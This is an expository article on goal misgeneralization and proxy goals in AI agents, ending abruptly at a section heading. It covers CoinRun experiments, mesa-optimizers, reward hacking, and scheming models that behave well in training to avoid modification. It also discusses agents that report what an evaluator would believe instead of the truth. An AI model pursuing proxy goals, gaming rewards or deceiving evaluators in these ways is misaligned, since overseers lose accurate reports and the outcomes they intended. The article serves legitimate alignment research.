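# Proxy goals: what AI agents learn instead of the intended objective

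## What a proxy goal is, and how it relates to mesa-objectives and Goodhart's law

In the video game CoinRun, an AI agent learns to reach a coin that always lies at the right end of the level. When researchers move the coin after training, the agent often runs past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and clearing obstacles.

The agent has learned a *proxy goal*, which is a goal that leads to the same behaviour as the intended one in most training situations but to different behaviour in some new ones. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to pursue, in this case getting the coin. The proxy goal here is something like "get to the end of the level". While the coin is at the end, nobody watching the agent play could tell which of the two goals it pursues. Some papers call the intended goal the intended objective or the true goal, and the proxy goal a proxy objective.

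CoinRun agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a *reward function* scores what it does, and training adjusts the agent towards higher scores. This produces a *policy*, the learned rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave their agent 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. The reward function was right, because the agent earned points only for doing what its designers wanted, but the agent still learned a different goal.

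Moving the coin is a *distribution shift*, a change between the situations an agent sees in training and those it meets afterwards. Not every shift exposes a proxy goal. New scenery wouldn't affect this agent's score if the coin stayed at the end. To expose the proxy goal, a shift must include a *distinguishing situation*, in which pursuing the proxy goal gives a worse result by the intended goal. The training levels contained none. When the training data fit two goals equally well, *inductive bias* determines which one the agent learns. This is the tendency of a model and its training method to settle on some solutions over others that fit just as well.

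After a distribution shift, an agent may suffer a *capability failure*, in which it no longer does anything competent. It might get stuck or walk into an enemy, for example. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent stays capable but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training feedback was correct. Langosco and colleagues think this may be more dangerous than the accidents an incompetent agent can cause, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

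### Where the term comes from

The worry predates the experiment. Langosco and colleagues trace it to informal writing by Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2016, along with a comparison to evolution that is still common in this literature. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but it produced creatures who care about food and love.

Two years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) introduced a related concept, the "reward-result gap". This is the difference between the reward an agent was trained on and the reward function it seems to be maximizing, which is inferred from its behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning. The paper lists many possible causes, including rewards that come too rarely, training that stalls, agents that explore too little and changes in the situations an agent faces. The term therefore covers agents that never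 learned the task properly as well as agents that learned a proxy for it.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described a closer concept, "proxy alignment", in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They imagined an agent trained to reach a door in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might head for the doors or for the red objects, and it would navigate well either way. They observed that a system's capabilities might carry over to a new setting while its objective does not, and later work relies on this distinction.

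By 2020 Hubinger was calling this an "objective robustness failure", and the first public version of the CoinRun paper used that phrase in 2021. Rohin Shah of DeepMind proposed "goal misgeneralization" instead. Langosco and colleagues switched to it, partly so that the field would have one name for the problem and partly to avoid confusion with *reward misspecification*, where the training feedback itself rewards something the designers do not want.

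### Two definitions from 2022

Any definition of a goal has to account for how easily people read goals into things that have none. They could say, for example, that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes up this problem from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes explaining a system by its physics from explaining it as if it had beliefs and desires. Physics is the better explanation for the stone, because Newton's laws explain why it falls along a parabola and a desire to reach the ground does not. Neither explanation is clearly better for a thermostat, because the rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is clearly better explained as having a goal, even when it plays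 without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They describe a *device* by the output it gives for each input, and an *agent* by the function it optimizes. Langosco and colleagues based their definition on this calculation.

Take a path τ, the record of what a system did in its environment. For each candidate reward function R, work out p(τ | R), the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce that path. Multiply by a prior weight w(R), which expresses how plausible R was beforehand, and add up the results:

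A(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · w(R), summed over all candidate reward functions R.

Then do the same for devices d, meaning policies that nobody assumes to be optimizing anything:

D(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · w(d), summed over all candidate devices d.

If A(τ) is larger than D(τ), the path looks more like the work of an agent with a goal. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, it gets low reward and A(τ) exceeds D(τ) on average over the paths it produces. The calculation also suggests which goal the policy has, because it weights each R in proportion to p(τ | R) · w(R).

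Langosco and colleagues checked this in a gridworld, a small maze made of squares, with one candidate reward function for each square the agent could reach. They generated four kinds of path. The middle columns below give negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | As agent | As device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same start and goal as in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
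| Goal moved; policy goes to the old location (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved; policy gets stuck (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Start and goal vary; policy reaches the goal anyway | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misgeneralizing path is millions of times more likely if an agent produced it than if a device did. The stuck path is modestly more likely under the device explanation. The test gives the same result for the second and fourth rows because it separates competent behaviour from incompetent behaviour, and only the reward separates the right goal from the wrong one. The definition therefore depends heavily on the term "low reward", which it never makes precise. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call the definition semi-formal for this reason.

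Langosco and colleagues admit that the definition also has a practical limit. One can list every possible goal in a small grid, but in a large environment it is hard even to specify a sensible prior over goals, and the calculations quickly become infeasible. The gridworld result shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but it doesn't show that anyone could apply it to a large model.

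*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem by which goals a system's behaviour is consistent with, without any calculation. Behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view it as performing that task well there, with no further tuning. Behaviour is usually consistent with several goals, and in training these include both the intended goal and the proxy. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the behaviour is no longer consistent with the intended goal but is consistent with some other goal, and the system is still capable of the intended task. A system is capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do it, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, compared with being taught from scratch.

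In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI assistant learns to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually meets her friends in restaurants. Its behaviour fits both the goal "book restaurants" and the goal "book whatever she prefers". During the pandemic, she prefers video calls. If the assistant knows this and could easily arrange a call, but keeps booking tables, it meets every condition.

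The capability condition is where the two definitions part company. Suppose someone puts the coin on a ledge that the CoinRun agent never learned to climb, and the agent runs to the end of the level. Its path looks goal-directed and its reward is low, so by the first definition it has misgeneralized its goal. Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure, since the agent could not have got the coin anyway. Their version seems closer to what people worry about, and it applies to any learning system, including ones that never had a reward function. The price is a looser notion of capability, which they themselves offer as provisional. (A mathematical definition of the proxy goal itself came only in 2025.)

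Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues look only at the paths an agent takes, and Shah and colleagues say explicitly that the model need not have such a representation or a "desire" to pursue the goal. In both papers, "the agent's goal" is shorthand for a good explanation of the agent's behavior.

### Mesa-objectives: goals inside the model

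Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible settings of a network. The network it finds might sometimes be an optimizer too, for instance if it generates plans, predicts their results and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word they use as the opposite of "meta") and the objective that guides its search its *mesa-objective*.

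Programmers choose the reward function but not the mesa-objective. Training selects networks by what they do, so any mesa-objective that produces good enough behaviour can survive. A mesa-objective that matches the reward in training but not elsewhere is called "pseudo-aligned", and proxy alignment is the main way this could happen. Hubinger and colleagues describe two basic forms of proxy alignment, using two imaginary cleaning robots as examples.

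The first robot's mesa-objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. Sweeping makes floors clean, so the robot scores well in training. This is *side-effect alignment*, in which pursuing the proxy brings about the intended result as a side effect. When the robot later gets the chance, it scatters the dust back onto the floor so that it can sweep again.

The second robot's mesa-objective is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the floor is the easiest source of dust, so the robot cleans the floor. This is called *instrumental alignment* because the robot does what its designers want only as a means to something else. When it later comes across a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil.

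The two robots differ in the direction of cause and effect. The first robot's proxy (sweeping) causes the intended result (a clean floor), while the second robot's proxy goes up because the floor gets cleaned. In the general case, some third factor raises both the proxy and the intended result, so when the robot pursues that factor for its own objective, it also advances the designers' objective. The link between proxy and result holds in the training environment but can fail elsewhere, either because the proxy stops producing the result or because a better way to increase the proxy becomes available.

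A mesa-objective can cause this kind of trouble without being a proxy. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that wants to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence and mistakenly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. It cleans well because of this mistake, and would stop if it learned that the dirt still exists.

An agent can have a proxy goal without any of this machinery, however. A robot with no planning, only a reflex that steers its nozzle towards the nearest dusty-looking surface, would also clean the floor in training and go for the flowerpot afterwards. From outside, it might look identical to the planning robot. Hubinger and colleagues say that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. They use a separate term, *behavioral objective*, for the goal a system appears to pursue, and Langosco and colleagues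 adopted this notion. An experiment that records only what an agent does can therefore provide evidence of a proxy goal, but it cannot establish that the agent has a mesa-objective.

The two 2022 papers describe the relation slightly differently. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as the type of goal misgeneralization that involves explicit search. Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct phenomena that can overlap. Goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and a mesa-optimizer can have the right objective and still be a problem, for instance if it pursues that objective by means nobody wants. They add that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization. The second account is more exact, since Hubinger and colleagues allow for mesa-optimizers whose objective matches the reward everywhere, and those do not misgeneralize. If Shah and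 colleagues are read as describing only *misaligned* mesa-optimizers, the two accounts mostly agree.

### The designer's proxy and Goodhart's law

The word "proxy" has a second use in this field, which causes a good deal of confusion. A *designer's proxy* is a reward or measure that people choose to stand in for what they want. In a well-known boat-racing game, the designers chose to reward collecting "powerups", and the trained boat went round in circles collecting them instead of following the track. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, learned the goal of getting to the end of the level without anyone choosing it.

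Reward scores can help distinguish the two problems. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system that exploits a misspecified reward behaves badly but scores high on that reward, as the circling boat did. A system that misgeneralizes scores low on the reward it trained on because it is pursuing a different goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, gets no reward when it misses the coin. If designers can keep measuring reward after training, a drop can alert them to a proxy goal, but they would miss the boat's problem because its reward would stay high.

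Shah and colleagues describe reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization in terms of three objectives: the ideal one that the designers have in mind, the one they actually use to build the system, and the one that best describes what the system ends up doing. Reward misspecification is a gap between the first and the second, where the feedback is incorrect. Goal misgeneralization is a gap between the second and the third, where the feedback is correct but incomplete because it fits more than one goal. Researchers often call these the outer and inner alignment problems, although Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced those terms, reserved "inner" for mesa-optimizers. A single system can have both gaps.

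Goodhart's law is mainly about the proxies that designers choose. In its loose modern form, it holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimize it. The economist Charles Goodhart originally remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people try to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

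*Regressional* effects arise because a measure is the goal plus some noise, so picking whatever scores highest also picks for noise. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), give the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If the noise is well-behaved, this still works to a degree, but the players are not as good as their height suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the result depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If this happens often enough, optimizing the measure hard can make things worse by the true goal.

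*Extremal* effects occur when optimization pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, wind damage may track an instrument's reading until the wind exceeds what the instrument can measure. *Causal* effects occur when someone acts on the measure without acting on what it measures, as when a teacher alters pupils' marks to raise them. *Adversarial* effects involve a second party with its own goals, as in the (possibly invented) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

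Several of these have close counterparts among learned proxy goals. The robot with the potted plant acts much like the teacher, raising the quantity it cares about in a way that doesn't make the floor cleaner. The CoinRun agent resembles the extremal case, because the coin and the end of the level coincided in one region but not in another. Hubinger and colleagues draw the parallel to the adversarial case, using a hypothetical mesa-optimizer that behaves well in training solely to avoid being modified. Training performance is then the proxy, performance after deployment is the goal, and the model is the agent with its own goals.

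Both kinds of proxy depend on a correlation that breaks, though often for different reasons. In a Goodhart effect, optimizing the proxy breaks the correlation. In CoinRun, the researchers broke it by moving the coin, and the agent would have kept collecting coins indefinitely if they had left the levels alone. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since an agent can also change its own surroundings until its old correlations fail. Still, Goodhart's law does not explain why the agent learned to head for the end of the level in the first place. Two policies that pursue different goals can have exactly the same training score, in which case optimizing the score cannot favor one over the other.

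A definition from the work on reward hacking (the exploitation of a flawed reward) makes the common part more exact. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

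A pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy is an improvement by one function and a loss by the other. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each but rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 point against 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 against 2), so the pair is hackable. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is not hackable, because no choice of rooms that earns more reward is ever worth less to the owner.

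Skalse and colleagues had designers' proxies in mind, but their definition is symmetric and does not depend on where either function came from, so one of the functions can be a goal that an agent learned. The definition is useful here because it holds only relative to a given environment. In the CoinRun training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" rank every policy the same way, so the pair is unhackable. Moving the coin makes the pair hackable, even though neither goal has changed.

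Skalse and colleagues also proved that such safety is rare. If all policies are allowed, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. Almost any real difference between a proxy and the true goal therefore means that some change of policy would improve one and worsen the other. The proof does not show that training will ever make that change, or that much is lost if it does, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative.

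Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict standard in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. They start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and count it as hackable only if optimizing the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. Whether a proxy counts as hackable therefore depends heavily on the reference policy, and "low reward" in the first 2022 definition implicitly depends on the same choice. A CoinRun agent that runs to the end of every level will hit some coins by accident. It does badly compared with an agent that fetches every coin, but perhaps not so badly compared with one that presses buttons at random.

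## Theory: why training can produce a proxy goal

Shah and colleagues show how easily two goals can fit the same training data, using an example with no neural network in it.

An AI assistant learns to book flights for Alice from the flights she chose in the past. It scores each flight on three features: the cost, the number of stops, and whether any of the journey is at night (1 if so, 0 if not). It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. It learns by searching for weights that give Alice's chosen flights the highest scores. Alice's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes cost and night flights, and strongly dislikes stops. The assistant happens to find the weights (1, −5, 2), so it counts high prices and night travel in a flight's favor.

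The first three rows below show one of the two choices in the training data, in which Alice took the flight costing 7. The last three show a later choice, invented for illustration, in which every flight is non-stop.

| Choice | Flight | Score with true weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Cost 7, non-stop, night | −7 − 3 = −10 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| Training | Cost 4, one stop, night | −4 − 5 − 3 = −12 | 4 − 5 + 2 = 1 |
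| Training | Cost 8, one stop, day | −8 − 5 = −13 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Later | Cost 3, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |
| Later | Cost 6, non-stop, day | −6 | 6 |
| Later | Cost 9, non-stop, night | −9 − 3 = −12 | 9 + 2 = 11 |

In training, both sets of weights pick the flight costing 7. In the later choice, Alice would take the cheapest flight, but the assistant books the most expensive one, which is at night and is her least favorite.

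A little algebra shows why the data allow this. Let c, s and n be the weights on cost, stops and night flights. Alice's two training choices imply only that 3c ≥ s, that n ≥ c + s and that c + n ≥ s. If s is a large negative number, almost any modest values of c and n satisfy all three inequalities. Alice's dislike of stops was enough to explain why she chose the non-stop flight both times, so the assistant learned very little about her other preferences.

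Shah and colleagues count the assistant's error as goal misgeneralization rather than a capability failure because the assistant could book the right flight if someone changed three numbers. They add that their account cannot predict which goal a system will learn when several fit its training. That depends on inductive bias and chance, such as the random values a network starts from.

### Why a proxy may be easier to learn

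Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why training might favour the proxy. They were writing about mesa-optimizers, but most of their reasoning makes sense for other agents too.

One reason training can produce a proxy goal is what Hubinger and colleagues call "pre-computation". An agent that cares only about the intended result has to work out, each time it acts, which option will lead there. If training instead gives the agent a goal that usually leads to the result, part of that work is already done, and the agent can use its computation to make better plans. This helps only if the link between proxy and result is fairly stable in training, though even an imperfect link may be useful. Hubinger and colleagues expect the pressure toward proxy goals to grow with the complexity of the environment, because there is more work to save and more proxies are available. Penalizing a network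 for slow computation, a possible safety measure, might make mesa-optimizers less likely to arise, but those that did arise would be more likely to have proxy goals, because such goals save computation.

Their main example is human evolution. People care about food, comfort and company, which used to go along with reproductive success. Someone who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out the value of each. A child would avoid stubbing its toe only after realizing that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much slower than reacting to pain.

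The toe example also shows why the timing of feedback matters. Pain follows the mistake immediately and every time, while any effect on reproduction is tiny and decades away. Similarly, when an agent's reward is rare or comes long after the actions that earned it, the agent can learn much more from a proxy that changes at every step.

A proxy may also be simpler to represent than the intended goal. Each goal usually has many proxies, so there is a good chance that at least one is simpler. To care about their genes directly, early humans would have needed an inborn concept of DNA, since nothing they could see or hear would have led them to it. Food and pain, by contrast, are closely tied to the senses. Finally, training improves a network in small steps, and each step has to help given what the network can already do. Pursuing a proxy can help before the network has learned how the proxy relates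 to the intended result.

Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the analogy with evolution to survive "intense scrutiny", and call it an existence proof only "to some extent". They also note that evolution had to specify the brain through DNA, whereas a machine learning system may get useful information about its intended goal from its inputs. When the intended goal is simple and easy to observe, the same pressures could favour it over the proxy.

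### When the data could rule the proxy out

Making the training data more informative is not always enough to prevent a proxy goal. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the agent earns reward when the lamp is lit. One possible agent's goal is to press the button as often as it can, and another's is to get as much light as possible.

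Reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the button press, so a careful observer could infer from the timing that the reward is for the light, not the press. But both agents press the button as often as they can, so they receive exactly the same reward, and training that selects agents by their behaviour does not favour either one. It can favour one goal over the other only if the training situations make the two agents act differently.

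### Does the number of proxies make one likely?

The argument so far shows that training can produce a proxy goal. Some people also argue that it probably will, because far more proxy goals than intended goals fit the data. Hubinger and colleagues make this *counting argument* when they say that, if the training data cannot distinguish between many objectives, most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will have the wrong one.

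The flight example makes the argument look persuasive. Suppose we draw each of the three weights at random between −1 and 1 and keep only the draws that fit Alice's two training choices. About 81% of the remaining draws favour expensive flights, and only about 7% have the right sign on all three weights.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this kind of reasoning. They address a counting argument about "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its designers' goals until it can safely pursue its own, but their objection applies to proxy goals generally. They point out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything useful. For example, a network learning to add two four-digit numbers faces 100 million possible problems, and the network in the experiment they discuss was trained on 992 of them. Each of the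 other 99,999,008 problems could have any of 19,999 answers, so the functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere vastly outnumber the correct one. Yet networks trained like this do learn to solve new problems.

Networks can represent the bad functions, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but do no better than chance on other data. The resulting networks had settings quite close to those of good ones.

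Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability without a reason to favour some. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. They cite a standard example, Bertrand's paradox, in which one inscribes an equilateral triangle in a circle and then draws a random line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint.

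The 81% figure for the flights has the same weakness. If the assistant's search began with the assumption that nobody *likes* high prices, stops or night flights, every set of weights it could find would have the right signs. That assumption would change the inductive bias but not the training data.

In a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin" if one counts programs instead of behaviours. If all programs are 20 bits long, a behaviour that needs only 10 of those bits is produced by 1,024 programs, because the other 10 bits can take any values, while a behaviour that needs 18 is produced by only four. Counting programs therefore favours simple behaviours and predicts that networks will generalize. Byrnes thinks this corrected argument still gives reason to worry about a powerful AI that schemes, because such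 an AI would behave well in training whatever its goal was. He adds that such scheming is far beyond agents like the one in CoinRun.

Byrnes's answer repairs the argument, but the argument now depends less on the number of proxies than on how much weight the training method gives each one. Nobody can yet calculate these weights for a large network, so for ordinary proxies, Belrose and Pope seem right that a count alone is poor evidence. CoinRun supports them. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough for the agent to learn the intended goal, even though endless strange goals would still fit the training data.

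Belrose and Pope's second objection is more philosophical and less convincing here. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since snapping at either catches the same flies. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise inner goal to determine. In their view, evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and talking about goals is just a way to describe that behaviour. But both 2022 definitions of goal misgeneralization are also about behaviour, and the problem arises in situations that training did not cover.

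### When a proxy can pass training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves when a proxy goal is possible, without addressing how likely one is. It treats goals as reward functions and compares the best behaviour under the proxy goal with the best behaviour under the true goal.

To make this exact, they sort individual situations, called levels. R is the true goal, R̃ is the proxy goal, and V(π; θ) is the average total reward, measured by R, that a policy π earns in level θ.

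- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for R̃ in that level is also optimal for R.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for R̃ earns less than max V − C, where max V is the most that any policy could earn there by R.

Suppose a CoinRun level has two equally quick routes to the end, and the coin lies on one of them. An agent whose only goal is to reach the end might or might not collect the coin. The level still counts as distinguishing, because at least one way of pursuing the proxy misses the coin.

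A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* occurs when C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The shift is worrying when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes average reward over a fixed set of training levels. Real training never reaches the exact maximum, so they assume it may stop at any policy within ε of the best average, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best possible result there by more than βC.

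Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing and that training stops within 0.02 of the best average return. A policy that pursues only the proxy loses nothing in the other 99% of levels. It can lose at most 1 point in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most 0.01, which is within the 0.02 limit. Now suppose that 99% of deployment levels are distinguishing, with C = 0.95. The same policy can lose more than 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94 out of a possible 1.

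More precise training would rule out this particular policy, but the precision needed depends on how rare the distinguishing levels are. If there are none, as in the original CoinRun training, no precision is enough, because the theorem holds even when α and ε are both zero. But the theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out inductive bias.

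### Training against the worst case

Their remedy is to change what training optimizes. The *regret* of a policy in a level is the gap between what it earns and what the best possible policy would earn there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), where the maximum is over all policies π′.

In *minimax regret* training, an adversary looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimize that maximum. The second theorem is that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable is within ε of optimal in deployment, whatever mixture of the available levels deployment contains.

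The theorem assumes that the agent can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle act optimally in every level, with no regret. A policy within 0.02 of that ideal has an expected regret of at most 0.02 in every level. The pure proxy policy from the example has a regret of more than 0.95 in some levels, and the adversary would choose those levels even though they made up only 1% of the original training set.

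The adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest, rather than levels where its score is lowest, because some levels may be impossible. If a wall completely surrounds the coin, every policy scores zero, and an adversary looking for the lowest score could keep choosing that level, which would teach the agent nothing. The agent's regret there is zero because no policy could have done better, so an adversary looking for high regret would not favor that level.

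The guarantee assumes that the designers can train the agent in levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal once the adversary has found them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. The designers don't need to know in advance what the proxy is. In practice, the adversary also has to estimate the best possible score in each level, which can be hard, and it may miss the worst levels. In grid-world tests, current versions of the method resisted proxy goals better than ordinary training did, but not in every case.

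### When nobody can check the right answer

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more pessimistic theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They study how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its evaluators cannot check. Honesty here means giving the answer the AI considers most probable. They conclude that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

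Suppose an AI learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. The engineer marks every training example correctly but would miss subtle bugs in harder code. The AI could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer will think. Both earn full marks in training. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that predicts what the engineer will think an *evaluation simulator*.

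Their proof starts from a general result about any two goals that have the same optimal policies throughout training but differ greatly somewhere else. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly in all situations also acts optimally by the intended goal in training, so the feedback gives no reason to reject it. It does badly by the intended goal in situations outside training where the two goals differ greatly. This result is close to the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues in the case where training contains no distinguishing levels.

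Friedl and colleagues apply the result to honesty by comparing a goal that rewards the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards the answer the evaluator would give. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the two goals have the same optimal policies in training. If the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training, the goals reward different answers in that situation, and the training method may have produced an agent with either goal.

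The theorem assumes that the training method is "indifferent" between agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it might produce any of them. If developers knew that their method had an inductive bias towards honesty, the theorem would not apply. The theorem rules out a guarantee from feedback alone, but it does not estimate how often training would produce an evaluation simulator.

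This is compatible with the minimax regret result, even though that result guarantees the intended behaviour using feedback alone, because the two rest on opposite assumptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train the agent in every kind of situation it will meet, with correct reward, whereas Friedl and colleagues assume that training leaves some situations out and that the evaluator would judge some of those wrongly.

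The regret method would not help in the code example. If the developers leave the hard code out of training, the adversary cannot choose it, and both goals still fit. If they include it, the engineer marks some buggy code as correct, and an honest AI loses reward for disagreeing. Measured by that reward, the honest AI has high regret and the evaluation simulator has none, so the method would favour the simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, *every* agent that performs optimally is dishonest. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent cannot predict them.

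Giving the evaluator better tools can move a question from the pessimistic case to the optimistic one. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers could only infer from irregularities in Uranus's orbit until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, a test that exposes the hidden bugs would let the engineer mark the hard code correctly, and the developers could then include that code in training. Friedl and colleagues doubt that this will ever be possible for every fact of interest.

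## Experiments with agents in games and simulated worlds

The theorems do not determine which goal an agent learns in practice, because they do not account for inductive bias. Experiments can show which goal a particular agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments designed to show goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning.

### CoinRun

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a set of simple video games in which a program generates new levels, so an agent can't do well by memorizing a route. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen. In the training levels, the coin lies next to a wall at the right-hand end, and the level ends when the agent reaches the coin.

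Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it with the coin in random places. The network generally ran past the coin, regardless of the random settings it started training with.

The obstacles varied across the hundred thousand training levels, which taught the agent to cope with unfamiliar ones, but the coin was always at the end. That is why moving the coin in just 2% of levels helped so much, and moving it in more levels helped further.

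Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had some memory of earlier frames. They varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within the last 20% of the level. That was enough for the agent to collect coins even in the first 80% of a level, where it had never seen one during training.

### Does the agent ignore the coin entirely?

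Because the agent hits some coins by accident, its score means little without knowing how many it would get if it couldn't see them.

Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that ignored the coin would run past it to the end of the level. Their agent did so less often, even when the coin had never moved in training, which suggests that the coin influenced it somewhat. Shah and colleagues instead made the coin invisible to their trained agent. Its reward hardly changed over 1,000 episodes for each of ten training runs, so they concluded that it only ever hit coins by chance.

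In a third comparison, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that their conventionally trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 CoinRun test levels. A crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the small difference may be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

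These results do not necessarily conflict, because the teams trained different agents and measured different things. For instance, Langosco and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent reached the end of the level, so a few extra deaths would also have lowered their figure. The test by Shah and colleagues isolates the coin's effect best of the three, because it changes only the coin's visibility. The coin probably had a weak effect on some of these agents and none on others.

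### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agent has two parts that share most of one network. The *actor* chooses actions. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses those estimates to adjust the actor.

Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they mapped which pixels influenced the estimates, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

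The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. If the actor had learned to value the wall, as the critic had, it would have stopped there or come back, so the researchers could tell that it had learned to move right instead.

This test rules out one rival explanation of the main result, that the agent was heading for the wall. It also means that fixing the critic might not be enough. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could misgeneralize this way even if its critic had learned to value exactly the right thing.

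### Corners, colours and keys

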